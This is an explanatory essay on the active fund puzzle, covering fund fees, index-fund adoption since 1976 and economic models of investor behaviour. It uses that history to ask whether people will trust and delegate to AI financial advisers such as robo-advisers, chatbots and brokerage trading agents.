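# Will People Trust AI Advisers That Outperform? Evidence from the Active Fund Puzzle

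## The active fund puzzle and the question it raises about AI advice

The active fund puzzle is that people keep large investments in actively managed funds even though, on average and after fees, those funds return less than cheap funds that copy a market index. Economists have studied it for three decades, mostly to learn how people choose investments and whether professional managers have skill worth paying for. The puzzle is also relevant to whether people will trust the software that now gives financial advice, some of which may come to outperform human advisers. The history of funds shows how quickly people move their money to something that costs less and performs better.

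### Gruber's statement of the puzzle

Martin Gruber, a finance professor at New York University, gave the puzzle its usual form in a 1996 article, *Another Puzzle* (reprinted as Gruber, 2010). He asked why actively managed mutual funds had grown so fast when they had performed worse on average than index funds. Mutual funds, which pool many investors' money and invest it for them, were then among the fastest-growing financial businesses in the United States. The number of American mutual funds rose from 564 in 1980 to 6,293 in 1996, and the share of households that owned one rose from 6% to 37%, according to Gruber's (2006) lecture slides, *The U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*.

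The funds' small annual shortfall adds up over a working life. *Another Puzzle* (Lim, 1997), a digest of Gruber's article for the CFA Institute, reports that the funds in his sample lagged the appropriate indexes by about 0.65 percentage points a year. Over thirty years, $10,000 grows to about $76,000 at 7% a year, but to only about $63,000 at 6.35%.

People might accept a lower return if they got something else in exchange. According to Gruber's slides, mutual funds sell customer services such as record keeping and daily valuation, low transaction costs, low-cost diversification, and professional management. Index funds also offer the first three, so an active fund adds only the manager's judgment about which securities to hold. Gruber estimated that active managers brought information worth 65 basis points a year and charged 130, twice as much.

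Gruber suspected that much of the money in poor funds belonged to a "disadvantaged clientele" of investors who lacked knowledge, had restricted choices or faced a tax bill if they sold. Economists have since proposed other explanations. The finance professors Lubos Pastor and Robert Stambaugh later found that active management was still popular despite what they called an unimpressive track record, and that index funds were still modest in size by comparison.

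### Funds, benchmarks and fees

An active fund has managers who choose investments in the hope of beating a market index. The index measures the performance of a basket of securities that represents a market or part of one. The most familiar is the S&P 500, which covers large American companies. Nobody can invest in an index directly, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, notes in its *Investor Bulletin* on the subject. Investors can instead buy an index fund, or passive fund, which holds all the securities in the index, or a sample of them, and tries to match the index's return.

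Most such funds weight companies by market capitalization, the share price multiplied by the number of shares. If one company makes up 3% of the index's total value, the fund puts 3% of its money there. The manager needs no analysts to pick stocks and seldom has to trade, which usually keeps costs down. However, the SEC warns that some index funds cost as much as active ones.

A fund's expense ratio is its yearly fee as a percentage of the money invested. Fidelity, a large fund company, cites 2024 industry averages of 0.05% for index mutual funds and 0.64% for active equity funds. On $5,000, that is $2.50 and $32 a year. The fund deducts the fee from its assets instead of sending a bill, so investors see only a slightly lower return.

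Judging a manager requires a benchmark, which is the return the client could have had without the manager. The benchmark has to match the kind of securities in the fund, since a manager of small-company shares may beat the S&P 500 only because small companies had a good year. Net alpha is the fund's return above such a benchmark, after fees. Gruber found an average net alpha of about minus 0.65% a year.

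### Sharpe's arithmetic

Five years before Gruber measured a shortfall, William Sharpe, who had just won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991) that some shortfall was unavoidable. His proof needs no theory of how markets work, only two definitions. Within a chosen market, such as the stocks in the S&P 500, a passive investor holds every security in proportion to its market value. An active investor is anyone else, including fund managers, pension funds and people who pick stocks at home.

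The market's return over a period is the average return on all the money in it, weighted by the amounts at the start. Let *w* be the share of the money that passive investors hold. Let *M* be the return on the market, *P* the return on the average passive dollar and *A* the return on the average active dollar, all before costs. Then

*M* = *w* × *P* + (1 − *w*) × *A*

Passive investors hold the market portfolio, so before costs they earn the market return. The market return is the weighted average of passive and active returns, so the average active dollar must also earn the market return before costs. Active managers also pay for research and more trading, so after costs the average active dollar earns less than the average passive dollar.

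In a hypothetical market, investors hold $100 billion of shares, $40 billion of it passively, and share prices rise by 10%. The total is now $110 billion, of which the passive holdings make up $44 billion and the active holdings $66 billion. The active investors started with $60 billion, so they have also gained 10%. If active management costs 1% of the money invested and passive management costs 0.1%, active investors keep about 9% and passive investors about 9.9%. Skill affects only how the active investors divide their $66 billion. If the managers of $20 billion earn 16%, the other $40 billion must earn 7% on average.

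Sharpe accepted that some managers win even after costs, but they must manage a minority of the actively managed dollars, and a client has to find them in advance. He attributed the many published comparisons that showed active managers ahead to faulty measurement. One common fault is to leave out funds that closed, usually after bad returns. In the data from Gruber's slides, the funds that did not survive lagged their benchmarks by about 2.75% a year. Another fault is to count every fund equally. Small funds tend to hold small companies, so a simple average of funds looks good whenever small companies do well. An asset-weighted average, which counts each fund in proportion to the money in it, avoids this distortion and shows what investors actually earned.

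Sharpe's broad definition of "active" also resolves an apparent conflict with Gruber. Sharpe's average active dollar only matches the market before costs, yet Gruber's managers added 65 basis points. Both can be true because mutual funds hold only part of the active money. As a group, they can beat the market if other active investors, such as individuals trading on their own account, lose what the funds gain. Sharpe explicitly allowed for this case, and even for professionals who come out ahead after costs. Gruber's funds beat the market before costs but charged twice what they added.

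The most serious challenge to the proof is to its claim that passive investors earn the market return. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, observes that the market portfolio keeps changing as companies issue shares, buy them back, go public, and enter or leave an index. Even passive investors therefore have to trade to keep holding the market, and they may get bad prices. When a company joins an index, the funds that copy the index all buy at about the same time and push the price up, so active investors who bought earlier can sell to them at a profit. In new share offerings, informed investors ask for the underpriced issues, which leaves passive investors with more of the overpriced ones. Active investors as a whole can therefore beat passive investors before fees.

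Lasse Heje Pedersen is a principal at the investment firm AQR as well as a professor, so he has an interest in the answer. But his logic holds, and Sharpe had set aside the trades of passive investors in a footnote. The argument shows only that active management *can* be worth a positive fee in aggregate. Whether it is worth the fee that funds charge is an empirical question. Pedersen calls the low-cost index fund one of the most investor-friendly inventions in finance and says his argument does not excuse expensive managers who add little. He adds that somebody has to do research, because if every investor bought blindly, any company could sell shares at any price. In the continuing dispute, the CFA Institute blog post *From Sharpe to Pedersen* (2025) describes Sharpe's article as "near scripture" for passive investing but takes Pedersen's side.

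### From index funds to AI advisers

Index funds cost less than active funds and did better on average, and a short proof explained why. Yet it took more than four decades after the first one opened to the American public in 1976 for them to hold about half of the money in US funds. If AI advisers come to outperform human ones, will people adopt them any faster?

The comparison is imperfect because financial advice covers more than picking stocks. An AI system that picks stocks is an active investor like any other, and its gains come from other investors' losses. One such system may beat the market, but by Sharpe's argument, if most active money moved to similar systems, the average active dollar would still earn the market return before costs, apart from the trading gains that Pedersen describes. An adviser who moves a client from a fund that charges 0.64% to a similar one that charges 0.05%,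 or who diversifies savings held in a single company's shares, makes the client better off without beating anyone. An AI adviser can "outperform" in this way for every client at once. This is also easier to verify than stock-picking skill, since fees are known in advance, while a few years of good returns may be luck.

Medicine serves as a comparison because doctors can often tell within days or weeks whether a diagnosis was right, and a correct diagnosis for one patient does not make another patient worse off. If people hesitate to use better AI advice even in medicine, the difficulty of measuring performance cannot fully explain why they hesitate in finance.

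### Three kinds of automated adviser

The oldest of the three is the robo-adviser, a service that uses fixed rules to build and rebalance a portfolio based on a client's answers to a questionnaire. According to the SEC, the questionnaire usually covers goals, time horizon, income and other assets, and tolerance for risk. The SEC (2017) described robo-advisers as registered investment advisers that work online, "often with limited human interaction", and issued guidance on how they should meet their legal duties to disclose information and give suitable advice. In hybrid advice, a human adviser talks to the client while the algorithm manages the portfolio.

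A chatbot is a conversational system built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT. It will answer almost any question about money, but it holds no assets and places no orders, so the user decides whether to act on the answer. According to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, although tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably come under its rules.

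The newest kind of AI adviser trades for the client. In May 2026 the American brokerage Robinhood let customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated trading account (Robinhood, 2026). The agent can use only the money in that account and can place orders without the customer's approval of each one. The customer can disconnect it at any time but, under the company's terms, bears all the risk. That version suited people with some technical skill, but in September the company began offering a ready-made agent to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026). The user picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and types instructions in plain English, from a single purchase to a standing order to check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold.

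Robinhood says that hosting these agents is not giving financial advice, and Roberts notes that nobody yet knows who would be liable if one went wrong. A robo-adviser can do less, but the firm behind it has legal duties. Comparisons of the share of people who use each should account for this legal difference as well as the difference in technology.

### Three meanings of trust

Trust in an adviser can mean at least three things. A person may believe that the adviser's advice is accurate, consult the adviser by asking for advice and taking it into account, or delegate by letting the adviser make and carry out the decisions.

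These often do not go together. Someone can rate a chatbot as accurate and never ask it about money, or ask it every day while expecting it to be wrong fairly often, because asking is free and the answers are easy to check. Delegation does not require much belief either. Workers whose employer places their pension contributions in a particular fund have delegated to its manager, perhaps without knowing the manager's name. So the fact that people have delegated billions to active managers is very little evidence of whether they expected those managers to beat the market.

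Whether a customer consults an AI agent or delegates to it can depend on a single setting. Robinhood states on its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, that customers review each trade before the agent places it, with approvals "turned on by default". A customer who reads each proposal and sometimes refuses is consulting the agent. One who switches approvals off is delegating to it, and so, in practice, is one who approves everything unread. The number of accounts alone would not show how many customers are consulting and how many are delegating.

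### What each kind of evidence can show

Market records (fund returns, fees and the movement of money between funds) are the best evidence on delegation because they cover decades and involve people's own savings. However, they show little about why people move their money. An investor who switches from an active fund to an index fund may have studied performance, noticed a lower fee, or hired a new financial adviser who is paid differently. Economic theory helps by working out what each motive would predict, including whether well-informed investors could sensibly hold funds that lag.

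Field studies follow real advisers and their clients, and can show whether the advisers' pay or their own mistaken beliefs shape what they recommend. But clients choose their advisers, which makes it hard to separate the effect of advice from the traits of the people who seek it. Experiments solve that problem by assigning people at random. A researcher can give two groups identical advice, tell one group that it came from a person and the other that it came from an algorithm, and attribute any difference in their choices to the label. Experiments can also measure pass-through, the share of a difference in advice that shows up in people's final decisions. However, they are less realistic, since most are short and put little money at risk.

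All of this assumes that AI advice is better. Only performance tests can establish that, and a high score on set questions does not guarantee good results for a client with complicated finances. The records of robo-advisers, AI-run funds and medical AI show how many people took up automated advice once it was on sale. Surveys are the most direct way to learn what people believe, though respondents may misreport what they do and may not know what they would do with a large sum. Forecasts of uptake and displacement (the loss of clients, fees or jobs by human advisers and fund managers to automated advice) have to draw on all of these sources, and they depend on the assumption that people will treat AI advisers as they have treated earlier products.

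## Fund returns, fees and the move to index funds since 1976

Gruber's estimate of the shortfall is now thirty years old. The most current record comes from Morningstar, an American fund-rating firm that compares active funds with competing index funds twice a year. Its *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) runs to June 2026 and covers 9,226 funds that hold about $29 trillion, roughly two-thirds of the money in American funds.

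### How active funds have done against index funds

Morningstar sorts funds into categories by what they hold, such as shares in large American companies or high-yield bonds. The success rate is the percentage of a category's active funds at the start of a period that still exist at the end and have returned more, after fees, than the asset-weighted average of the category's index funds.

A fund that closed during the period counts as a failure instead of dropping out of the record. The benchmark is the after-fee return of index funds that investors could have bought.

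The previous edition of *US Active/Passive Barometer* (Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara, 2026) gives figures for the ten years through 2025. The category for broad portfolios of large American companies began the decade with 383 active funds. About 239 survived, and about 31 of those beat the index funds, for a success rate of 8.1% of the original 383. Counting only the survivors would have given 13%.

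Across all categories, 25% of active funds survived and beat their index rivals over the ten years through June 2026, though the share varied a good deal with what the funds held.

| Type of fund | Ten-year success rate, to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Large US companies | 13% |
| Mid-sized US companies | 25% |
| Small US companies | 29% |
| Foreign and global stocks | 27% |
| Real estate | 43% |
| Bonds | 45% |
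| All categories | 25% |

Active funds do worse over longer periods. Of the active funds that held fast-growing large companies twenty years ago, 66% have closed and fewer than 1% beat the average index fund. The typical loss from a bad choice of large-company fund was also bigger than the typical gain from a good one.

Bonds look like the exception, and Morningstar still sees a strong case for active management there, but part of the advantage is compensation for risk. Active bond funds tend to lend to riskier borrowers than index funds do, which earns more as long as few borrowers default. Morningstar's success rate does not adjust for this risk, so a fund can count as a success without having any net alpha in Gruber's sense.

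The success rate also depends on the end date. It was 21% for the decade that ended in December 2025 and 25% for the decade that ended six months later. Because the rate counts narrow and wide wins equally, it helps to compare returns per dollar invested as well. According to Armour and colleagues, the average dollar in active funds earned more than the average dollar in index funds in 8 of 20 categories over the decade to 2025, including two of the three bond categories. Most of those leads were 0.4 percentage points a year or less. The deficits were larger in the categories where active funds did worst, at 1.3 points a year for broad large-company funds and 2.2 points for funds that invest in large growth companies.

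### Which active funds investors choose

People who buy active funds do avoid the worst of them. Over the ten years through June 2026, the average dollar in active funds earned more than the average active fund in 16 of 20 categories. Morningstar concludes that investors "have chosen active funds wisely".

Among broad large-company funds in the decade to 2025, the average active fund returned 12.2% a year, the average active dollar earned 13.2%, and the average dollar in index funds earned 14.5%. An active fund picked at random would have trailed the average index fund dollar by an average of 2.3 points a year. Active investors as a group narrowed that gap by about 1.0 point by putting more money in the better funds.

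Investors who pick better-than-average funds are probably, for the most part, picking cheaper ones. *2026 US Fund Fee Study* (Evens and McCann, 2026), another Morningstar report, puts the average fee of active US stock funds in 2025 at 1.00% when all funds count equally and 0.58% when they are weighted by size. The average dollar therefore paid about 0.4 percentage points less than the average fund charged. Across the nine categories of US stock funds, Armour and colleagues' figures show that the average dollar earned about 0.6 points a year more than the average fund. The comparison is rough, since the fees are for one year and the returns for ten, but it leaves little of the difference in returns to be explained by skill at picking good managers.

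Funds with higher fees also had lower returns. Armour and colleagues split the broad large-company funds into fifths by cost. Money in the cheapest fifth earned 14.0% a year, and money in the increasingly expensive fifths earned 12.8%, 12.5%, 11.7% and 11.3%. Even the cheapest fifth earned less than the index funds' 14.5%. Across all categories, 33% of the cheapest active funds succeeded in the decade to June 2026, compared with 20% of the most expensive.

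In 2025, investors put a net $694 billion into the cheapest fifth of all funds, active and passive, and withdrew a net $244 billion from the rest, according to Evens and McCann. The average fund charged 0.92% that year, but the average fee weighted by fund assets was 0.32%.

So investors do respond to quality, and most strongly to the part they can look up before they buy. An adviser, human or software, has a harder time persuading clients if they can only infer its advantage from years of results.

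### What the difference in fees amounts to

The average dollar in an active fund paid 0.57% in 2025 and the average dollar in an index fund paid 0.10%. If $100,000 grows at 7% a year before fees, after thirty years it becomes

- $100,000 × 1.0643³⁰ ≈ $648,500 in the active fund
- $100,000 × 1.0690³⁰ ≈ $740,200 in the index fund

The difference is about $91,700, nearly as much as the investor put in. Without fees, the investor would end up with about $761,200 after thirty years, so fees reduce the final sum by about $21,000 in the index fund and $112,700 in the active fund. The example assumes that both funds earn the same return before fees, which is Sharpe's result for the average actively managed dollar.

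Fund fees are only part of what people spend trying to beat the market. In *Presidential Address*, a lecture to the American Finance Association, Kenneth French (2008) estimated the total for US stocks. He added up the fees of mutual funds and hedge funds, the management costs of pension plans and other institutions, and what all investors paid to trade. He then subtracted what they would have paid if everyone had held the market passively and traded a tenth of it each year. The difference averaged 0.67% of the market's value per year from 1980 to 2006. In 2006 it was $101.8 billion, or more than $330 for every person in the United States.

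French concluded that a typical investor who switched to an index fund would have earned 0.67 points a year more. This holds only if index funds do not lose money to active traders, and Pedersen later argued that they might. French checked for such losses in Vanguard's Total Stock Market Index fund, which trailed the market by about 0.25 points a year from 1992 to 2006. The fund's fee explained 0.21 points of that gap, and the small amount of cash it had to hold explained the rest and slightly more. Any losses to active traders were therefore too small to see in this fund, though one fund over fourteen years is a limited test.

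The yearly cost hardly changed over the period because two shifts offset the savings from much cheaper trading and the spread of index funds. People moved from holding shares directly to holding mutual funds, which charge a yearly fee, and wealthy investors and institutions put money into hedge funds, whose fees averaged over 4% a year. Some institutions paid those hedge fund fees even as they moved their ordinary stock holdings into index funds. Investors who accept that one kind of active management is poor value may still buy another.

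### From one fund to more than half the money

Vanguard opened the first index mutual fund in 1976, but few households took notice for two decades. Morningstar's *Index funds have officially won* reports that by the mid-1990s indexing was "the rage among institutional investors" while retail buyers had little interest. Around that time, its writer predicted that index funds might one day hold 30% of fund assets, and readers thought the forecast brash.

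No single series covers the whole period. The 1984 and 2000 figures below come from French and count only mutual funds that hold US stocks. The 1995 and 2005 figures come from a Federal Reserve paper, *The Shift from Active to Passive Investing* (Anadu, Kruttli and colleagues, 2018), and count all mutual funds and exchange-traded funds. The figures from 2010 onward come from the fund industry's trade association, the Investment Company Institute, and leave out money market funds, which are close to cash. They are from its *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026) and, for the latest month, *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026).

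| Date | Index funds' share of US fund assets | Funds counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1.0% | US stock mutual funds |
| 1995 | 3% | All mutual and exchange-traded funds |
| 2000 | 9.8% | US stock mutual funds |
| 2005 | 14% | All mutual and exchange-traded funds |
| 2010 | 19% | Long-term funds |
| 2015 | 28% | Long-term funds |
| 2020 | 40% | Long-term funds |
| 2025 | 52% | Long-term funds |
| June 2026 | 53.7% | Long-term funds |

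The stock-only figures are a little high because indexing became popular first in stocks. In 1995, index funds held 4.7% of the money in US stock mutual funds.

Index funds overtook active funds in US stocks in August 2019, with $4.27 trillion in assets against $4.25 trillion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Changing Tide U.S. Passive Fund Assets Now Top Their Active Counterparts* (2019). Passive funds overtook active funds across the whole US fund market around New Year 2024. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Passive eclipses active in US fund market as assets swell to $13.3tn* gives Morningstar's totals for the end of December 2023 as about $13.3 trillion passive and just over $13.2 trillion active. Morningstar's *Active vs. Passive Mutual Fund Performance* (2026) puts this in 2024 and adds that the gap has widened since.

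Over the two years after 2023, the index share rose from 50% to 55% by Morningstar's count, about as fast as before. *The Battle of Passive vs. Active Reaches New Milestone* (2023), by the fund research firm Cerulli, had suggested that the move to passive funds might be slowing.

Index funds hold more than half of fund money but only a modest part of the stock market. At the end of 2025 they held 19% of the value of US stocks and active funds held 11%, according to the Investment Company Institute. Pension funds, hedge funds, insurers and individuals held most of the rest, some of it passively.

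### Why the money moved

**How advisers were paid.** In 1980 the expenses of a US stock mutual fund averaged 0.70% a year. Buyers also paid sales charges, or loads, which French estimated were equivalent to another 1.49% a year. The load was a commission for the broker who sold the fund, and many funds later added a yearly marketing charge, the 12b-1 fee, that also went to sellers. An index fund that charges 0.2% in total can't cover either payment, so brokers who lived on commissions had little reason to mention one.

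An adviser who charges the client directly, usually a percentage of the savings, earns nothing extra from a costly fund, and a cheap fund makes the adviser's own fee easier for the client to bear. Evens and McCann track the shift toward this kind of payment through share classes, the versions of a fund that differ in how the seller gets paid. Classes with a load and a 12b-1 fee held 42% of fund assets in 2005 and 11% in 2025, and investors have withdrawn more money from them than they put in for sixteen years in a row. Classes that pay sellers nothing have had net inflows for twenty years.

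The timing suggests that the end of commissions made the shift to index funds possible but did not trigger it. Loads had already fallen to the equivalent of 0.24% a year by 2000, when index funds still held less than a tenth of the money in stock mutual funds.

Clients do not keep the whole saving either. As Evens and McCann point out, people now pay in advice fees some of what they used to pay in fund fees, though the total has probably fallen. In the worked example, if the owner of the index fund also pays an adviser 1% a year, the $100,000 becomes about $558,300, $90,000 less than an active fund would yield without an adviser.

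An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange all day, so anyone with a brokerage account can buy it without going through the fund company or a commissioned seller. Most early ETFs copied an index, and passive funds still held 97% of ETF assets in March 2020, according to Anadu and colleagues. ETF fees average about half those of mutual funds.

ETFs account for most of the recent growth in indexing. Between 2010 and 2025, the index share of long-term fund assets rose by 33 percentage points. Index ETFs contributed 22 points, rising from 9% to 31% of assets, and index mutual funds contributed 11, with almost no gain since 2020. ETFs therefore gained twice as much share as index mutual funds, which offered much the same returns but were harder to buy and trade.

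Not all ETFs are passive, though. Fund companies opened many active ETFs in 2025, and one in five new funds that year was leveraged, meaning it magnifies daily price moves. The leveraged funds charged 1.17% on average. The convenience that helped index funds reach a mass market helps sell expensive products just as well.

Institutions took up indexing long before households did. According to survey figures that French used, American public pension funds held 25.8% of their US stocks passively in 1986, company pension plans with guaranteed benefits held 21.1%, and stock mutual funds held 0.8%. By 2006 the share had reached 52.7% for the public pension funds and 12.6% for the stock mutual funds.

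Retirement plans in which each worker has an individual account also moved toward index funds, and the passive share of their US stock holdings doubled from 17.9% in 1986 to 35.7% in 2006. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 then encouraged employers to enroll workers automatically and to choose a default fund for those who make no choice. The usual default is a target-date fund, which shifts from stocks toward bonds as retirement approaches, and many target-date funds hold index funds. A worker can therefore own index funds without having compared any funds. Published totals for fund flows combine this money with money people invested deliberately, so the effect of these defaults is hard to measure.

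Index funds that track the same index are nearly identical, so their providers compete on price. Fidelity opened index mutual funds with no fee in September 2018, and several of the largest funds now charge less than 0.05%. Over fifteen years, the cheapest tenth of all funds halved their fees, while the most expensive tenth cut theirs by 18%, according to Evens and McCann. The average fee that investors pay fell from 0.80% in 2006 to 0.32% in 2025. Active funds have also cut fees, which gives their clients less reason to move to index funds. In 2025, 37% of active funds reported lower expenses, compared with 24% of passive funds.

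### How much investors learned from performance

The simplest explanation for the move to index funds is that people saw active funds lag and moved their money. Anadu and colleagues list evidence of underperformance as one probable cause, along with lower costs, the theory that nobody can reliably beat an efficient market, ETFs, and regulators' attention to fees.

Differences between markets give this account some support. Active funds have done worst in large US stocks and best in bonds, and index funds are most widely used in stocks. In June 2026, index funds held 63.8% of the money in US stock funds and 38.2% of the money in bond funds, according to the Investment Company Institute. That month, investors withdrew a net $24 billion from active US stock funds and added $36 billion to active bond funds. We would expect this pattern if investors knew how active funds had performed. But it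 could also arise without that knowledge, because bonds are harder to index, since most trade rarely.

Timing is more of a problem for the learning account. French's measure of the cost of active investing stayed between 0.61% and 0.74% of market value in nearly every year from 1980 to 2006. Households therefore stood to gain about as much from switching to index funds in 1985, when hardly any had done so, as they did twenty years later. They may have needed that long to notice, but pension funds noticed much sooner, even though they had less to gain. French's figures imply that by indexing in 1986, the average mutual fund investor could have saved about 1.6 percentage points a year, including loads, while a company pension plan could have saved about a third of a point. Pension plans had professional staff, and nobody was earning a commission for steering them away from index funds.

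Anadu and colleagues compared active and passive stock mutual funds from December 2007 to mid-2009, during the financial crisis. The passive funds' returns were at least as poor, yet money flowed into them and out of the active ones. The same happened in bond funds during a sell-off in 2013. Index fund investors seem to react less to recent returns than active fund investors do. They may favor low-cost funds as a rule, or their contributions may be deducted from their pay every month whatever the market does.

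Much of the move to index funds may not come from investors changing their minds. Morningstar's *Worldwide Fund Flow Report 2024 in Review* notes that active stock funds lost $1.5 trillion over three years and attributes a sizable but unknown part of it to baby boomers cashing out their retirement accounts. If older savers withdraw from active funds to live on the money while younger savers start out in index funds, the index share rises even if nobody switches.

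From the end of 2016 to the end of 2025, investors withdrew a net $2.1 trillion from American active funds, about a fifth of the $9.9 trillion the funds held at the start. Rising markets more than made up for these withdrawals, and the funds finished the period with $16.1 trillion. These totals come from *The Passive vs. Active Fund Monitor* (Kerzérho, 2026), a report from the Canadian investment firm PWL Capital, which favors index funds but uses Morningstar's data. Some holders stay because they would owe tax on their gains if they sold, as Gruber suspected.

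Canada is the hardest case to explain if performance and price alone drove the shift to index funds. Between 2016 and 2025, the passive share of fund assets rose from 11.4% to 22.6% in Canada and from 34% to 55% in the United States. Canadian active funds took in a net C$151 billion over those ten years, even though Canadians had more to gain from switching. Their active funds cost 1.28% a year on average and their passive funds 0.29%, a gap of 0.99 percentage points, about twice the American one.

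Kerzérho does not test why Canada lags, but his fee figures suggest that the way funds are sold is part of the reason. Active mutual funds that pay commissions cost Canadians 1.92% a year on average, and those that come with fee-based advice cost 0.91%. Even index funds sold on commission cost 0.90%, more than the average American pays for active management. A Canadian saver whose adviser sells on commission may therefore never be offered an index fund at a fee low enough to make it attractive. Forecasts of AI adviser uptake based on the index-fund record depend heavily on whether they use Canada or the United States as the model.

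## Theories of why investors pay for funds that lag

Performance and price alone do not explain why Canadians stay with active funds. Economists have offered four main explanations for why people hold funds that lag: investors compete for good managers until the managers' advantage is gone, investors learn slowly, clients pay for reassurance, or better funds take effort to find. Each has different implications for an AI adviser that outperforms human ones.

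### Money follows skill until the advantage is gone

Some managers may be very good stock pickers even though their clients earn no more than the market. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) derives this result without assuming foolish investors or dishonest managers. In its model, managers differ in skill, nobody knows for certain who is skilled, and managers and investors learn from the same record of returns. Managers also find it harder to do well with more money, because their good ideas run out and their larger trades move prices against them.

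Investors put money into any fund that they expect to beat its benchmark after costs, and withdraw it from any fund that they expect to lag. The flows stop when the expected net alpha is zero:

gross skill − cost per dollar managed − fee = 0

Gross skill is the expected return above the benchmark on the first dollar managed. Suppose a manager has gross skill of 3% a year and charges a 1% fee, and the cost per dollar rises by half a percentage point for every $100 million in the fund.

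| Fund size | Gross skill | Cost | Fee | Net alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3% | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| $200 million | 3% | 1.0% | 1% | 1.0% |
| $300 million | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| $400 million | 3% | 2.0% | 1% | 0 |
| $500 million | 3% | 2.5% | 1% | −0.5% |

At $100 million, clients expect to beat the benchmark by 1.5 percentage points, so more invest. The fund stops growing at $400 million, when the manager collects $4 million a year and clients earn only the benchmark return. Because investors' money is plentiful and skill is scarce, the manager captures all the value of that skill.

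If the manager then has a good year and investors raise their estimate of gross skill to 4%, the fund grows to $600 million and expected net alpha returns to zero. In this model, good performance fades because investors respond to it sensibly. Many researchers had seen investors chase good returns that did not last and concluded that the investors were irrational.

The manager can earn slightly more by indexing some of the money. Beyond $300 million, another actively managed dollar costs more than it earns. A manager who picks stocks with $300 million and indexes the rest can expand the fund to $450 million and collect $4.5 million in fees, and the clients still break even. In the model this is harmless, because it only lets a manager with a fixed fee collect the full value of their skill. The financial press calls it closet indexing and tends to treat it as a way of overcharging.

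Berk and Green set the fee at 1.5% and then looked for the distribution of skill that best matched US data on how long funds survived between 1969 and 1999 and on how strongly money followed returns. They judged the match by eye. In the best match, the average manager had gross skill of 6.5% a year, and about 80% of managers had enough skill to cover the fee. If the model is right, clients' poor average returns do not show that managers lack skill. But Berk and Green inferred skill from survival and flows, so their estimate depends on the model's accuracy.

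The model does not fit Gruber's finding well. In the model, investors should leave a fund they expect to lag, so the average net alpha should be close to zero, but Gruber measured about minus 0.65%. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) adds that many investors also pay brokers and advisers to choose their funds, and that expensive funds tend to do worse than cheap ones even before fees. If high fees went to highly skilled managers, we would expect the reverse.

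Researchers have also questioned the workings of the model. Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2014), in *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, tested whether a fund does worse as it grows. All of their methods suggested that it does, but the estimates that avoided statistical biases were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green mishandled what happens when investment returns push a fund away from its best size. He proposes a different model in which investors still learn about managers' skill over time.

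Pastor and colleagues did find strong evidence that funds do worse as the active fund industry as a whole grows. That finding matters more for AI because thousands of people can run the same system in separate accounts. Suppose an AI system has a trading edge of 3% a year, and costs rise by half a point for every $100 million that follows its signals. If 10,000 customers with $40,000 each use it, they move prices about as much as a single $400 million fund would, which leaves an edge of 1%. If the seller charges 1%, the customers no longer beat the benchmark.

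Making the system free would not help its customers, because money would keep arriving until $600 million followed the signals and trading costs consumed the entire 3%. As a group, customers would earn the most, $4.5 million a year, if only $300 million followed the signals, but no single customer has a reason to stay out. Pastor and Stambaugh derived a similar result for the whole industry. In their model, when investors compete with one another and managers do too, active management grows to twice the size that would produce the most profit.

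By Berk and Green's reasoning, people would quickly adopt an AI that was better at picking stocks, and its customers' returns would soon look ordinary. Anyone who judged the AI only by those returns could mistake it for one with no skill. Advice to hold a cheaper fund stays useful as more people follow it, so investors as alert as those in Berk and Green's model would all take it.

### Slow learning from noisy returns

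Pastor and Stambaugh accepted that active funds had lagged and asked how much money sensible investors would still leave in them. In their model, a manager's results depend on how much money the whole industry manages. When few people search for mispriced stocks, bargains are easy to find. As more money joins the search, the bargains disappear. If *S* is the share of fund money under active management, then

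net alpha = *a* − *b* × *S*

where *a* is what the first active dollar would earn above the benchmark and *b* is how steeply that return falls as the industry grows. Investors know neither number and estimate both from the record.

Pastor and Stambaugh gave the investors in their model 44 years of data on American stock funds, through 2006, which led them to estimates of about 6% for *a* and 7% for *b*. Those estimates imply an expected net alpha of minus 1% if all fund money is active and about zero if 86% of it is. Active funds had trailed the market by 0.88% a year since 1962, mostly in years when nearly all the money was active. By the start of 2006 the active share had fallen to 87%, so investors with these beliefs could expect the poor record to end and keep 87% of their money in active funds.

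Investors who thought that the industry's size had no effect on returns would have taken each year's losses as a guide to the next year's and left. Chicago Booth Review's *Active Thinking* (2012) describes an earlier version of the calculation, in which the active fund industry would have disappeared by 1969.

Investors' beliefs change slowly because the record contains little information about *b*. To learn how active funds would do with half of the money, investors would need to see a period when the funds held half of it, but in 27 of the 44 years the funds held more than 99%. Investors therefore knew fairly well how active funds did at their current size but very little about how they would do at any other. As a result, investors moved money cautiously, which kept the share steady and gave them little new to learn from. In simulations of twenty more years, the typical uncertainty about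 *a* fell only from 3.0 percentage points to 2.6.

Returns are also noisy. Researchers usually want an average difference to be about twice its standard error before they rule out luck. The active industry's result varies by about 2 points from year to year, so a true shortfall of 0.65 points would take about 38 years to pass that test. A single fund is much harder to judge. The funds Berk and Green simulated varied around their benchmarks by about 9 points a year, a level the two considered realistic. With that much noise, a manager or an AI stock picker with a true advantage of one point a year would need more than 300 years to pass the same test.

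Pastor and Stambaugh also projected the active share forward from 2006. They expected it to fall from 87% to 72.5% after ten years and to 63.4% after twenty if active funds kept lagging by enough to pass the same test, which over twenty years means about 0.9 points a year.

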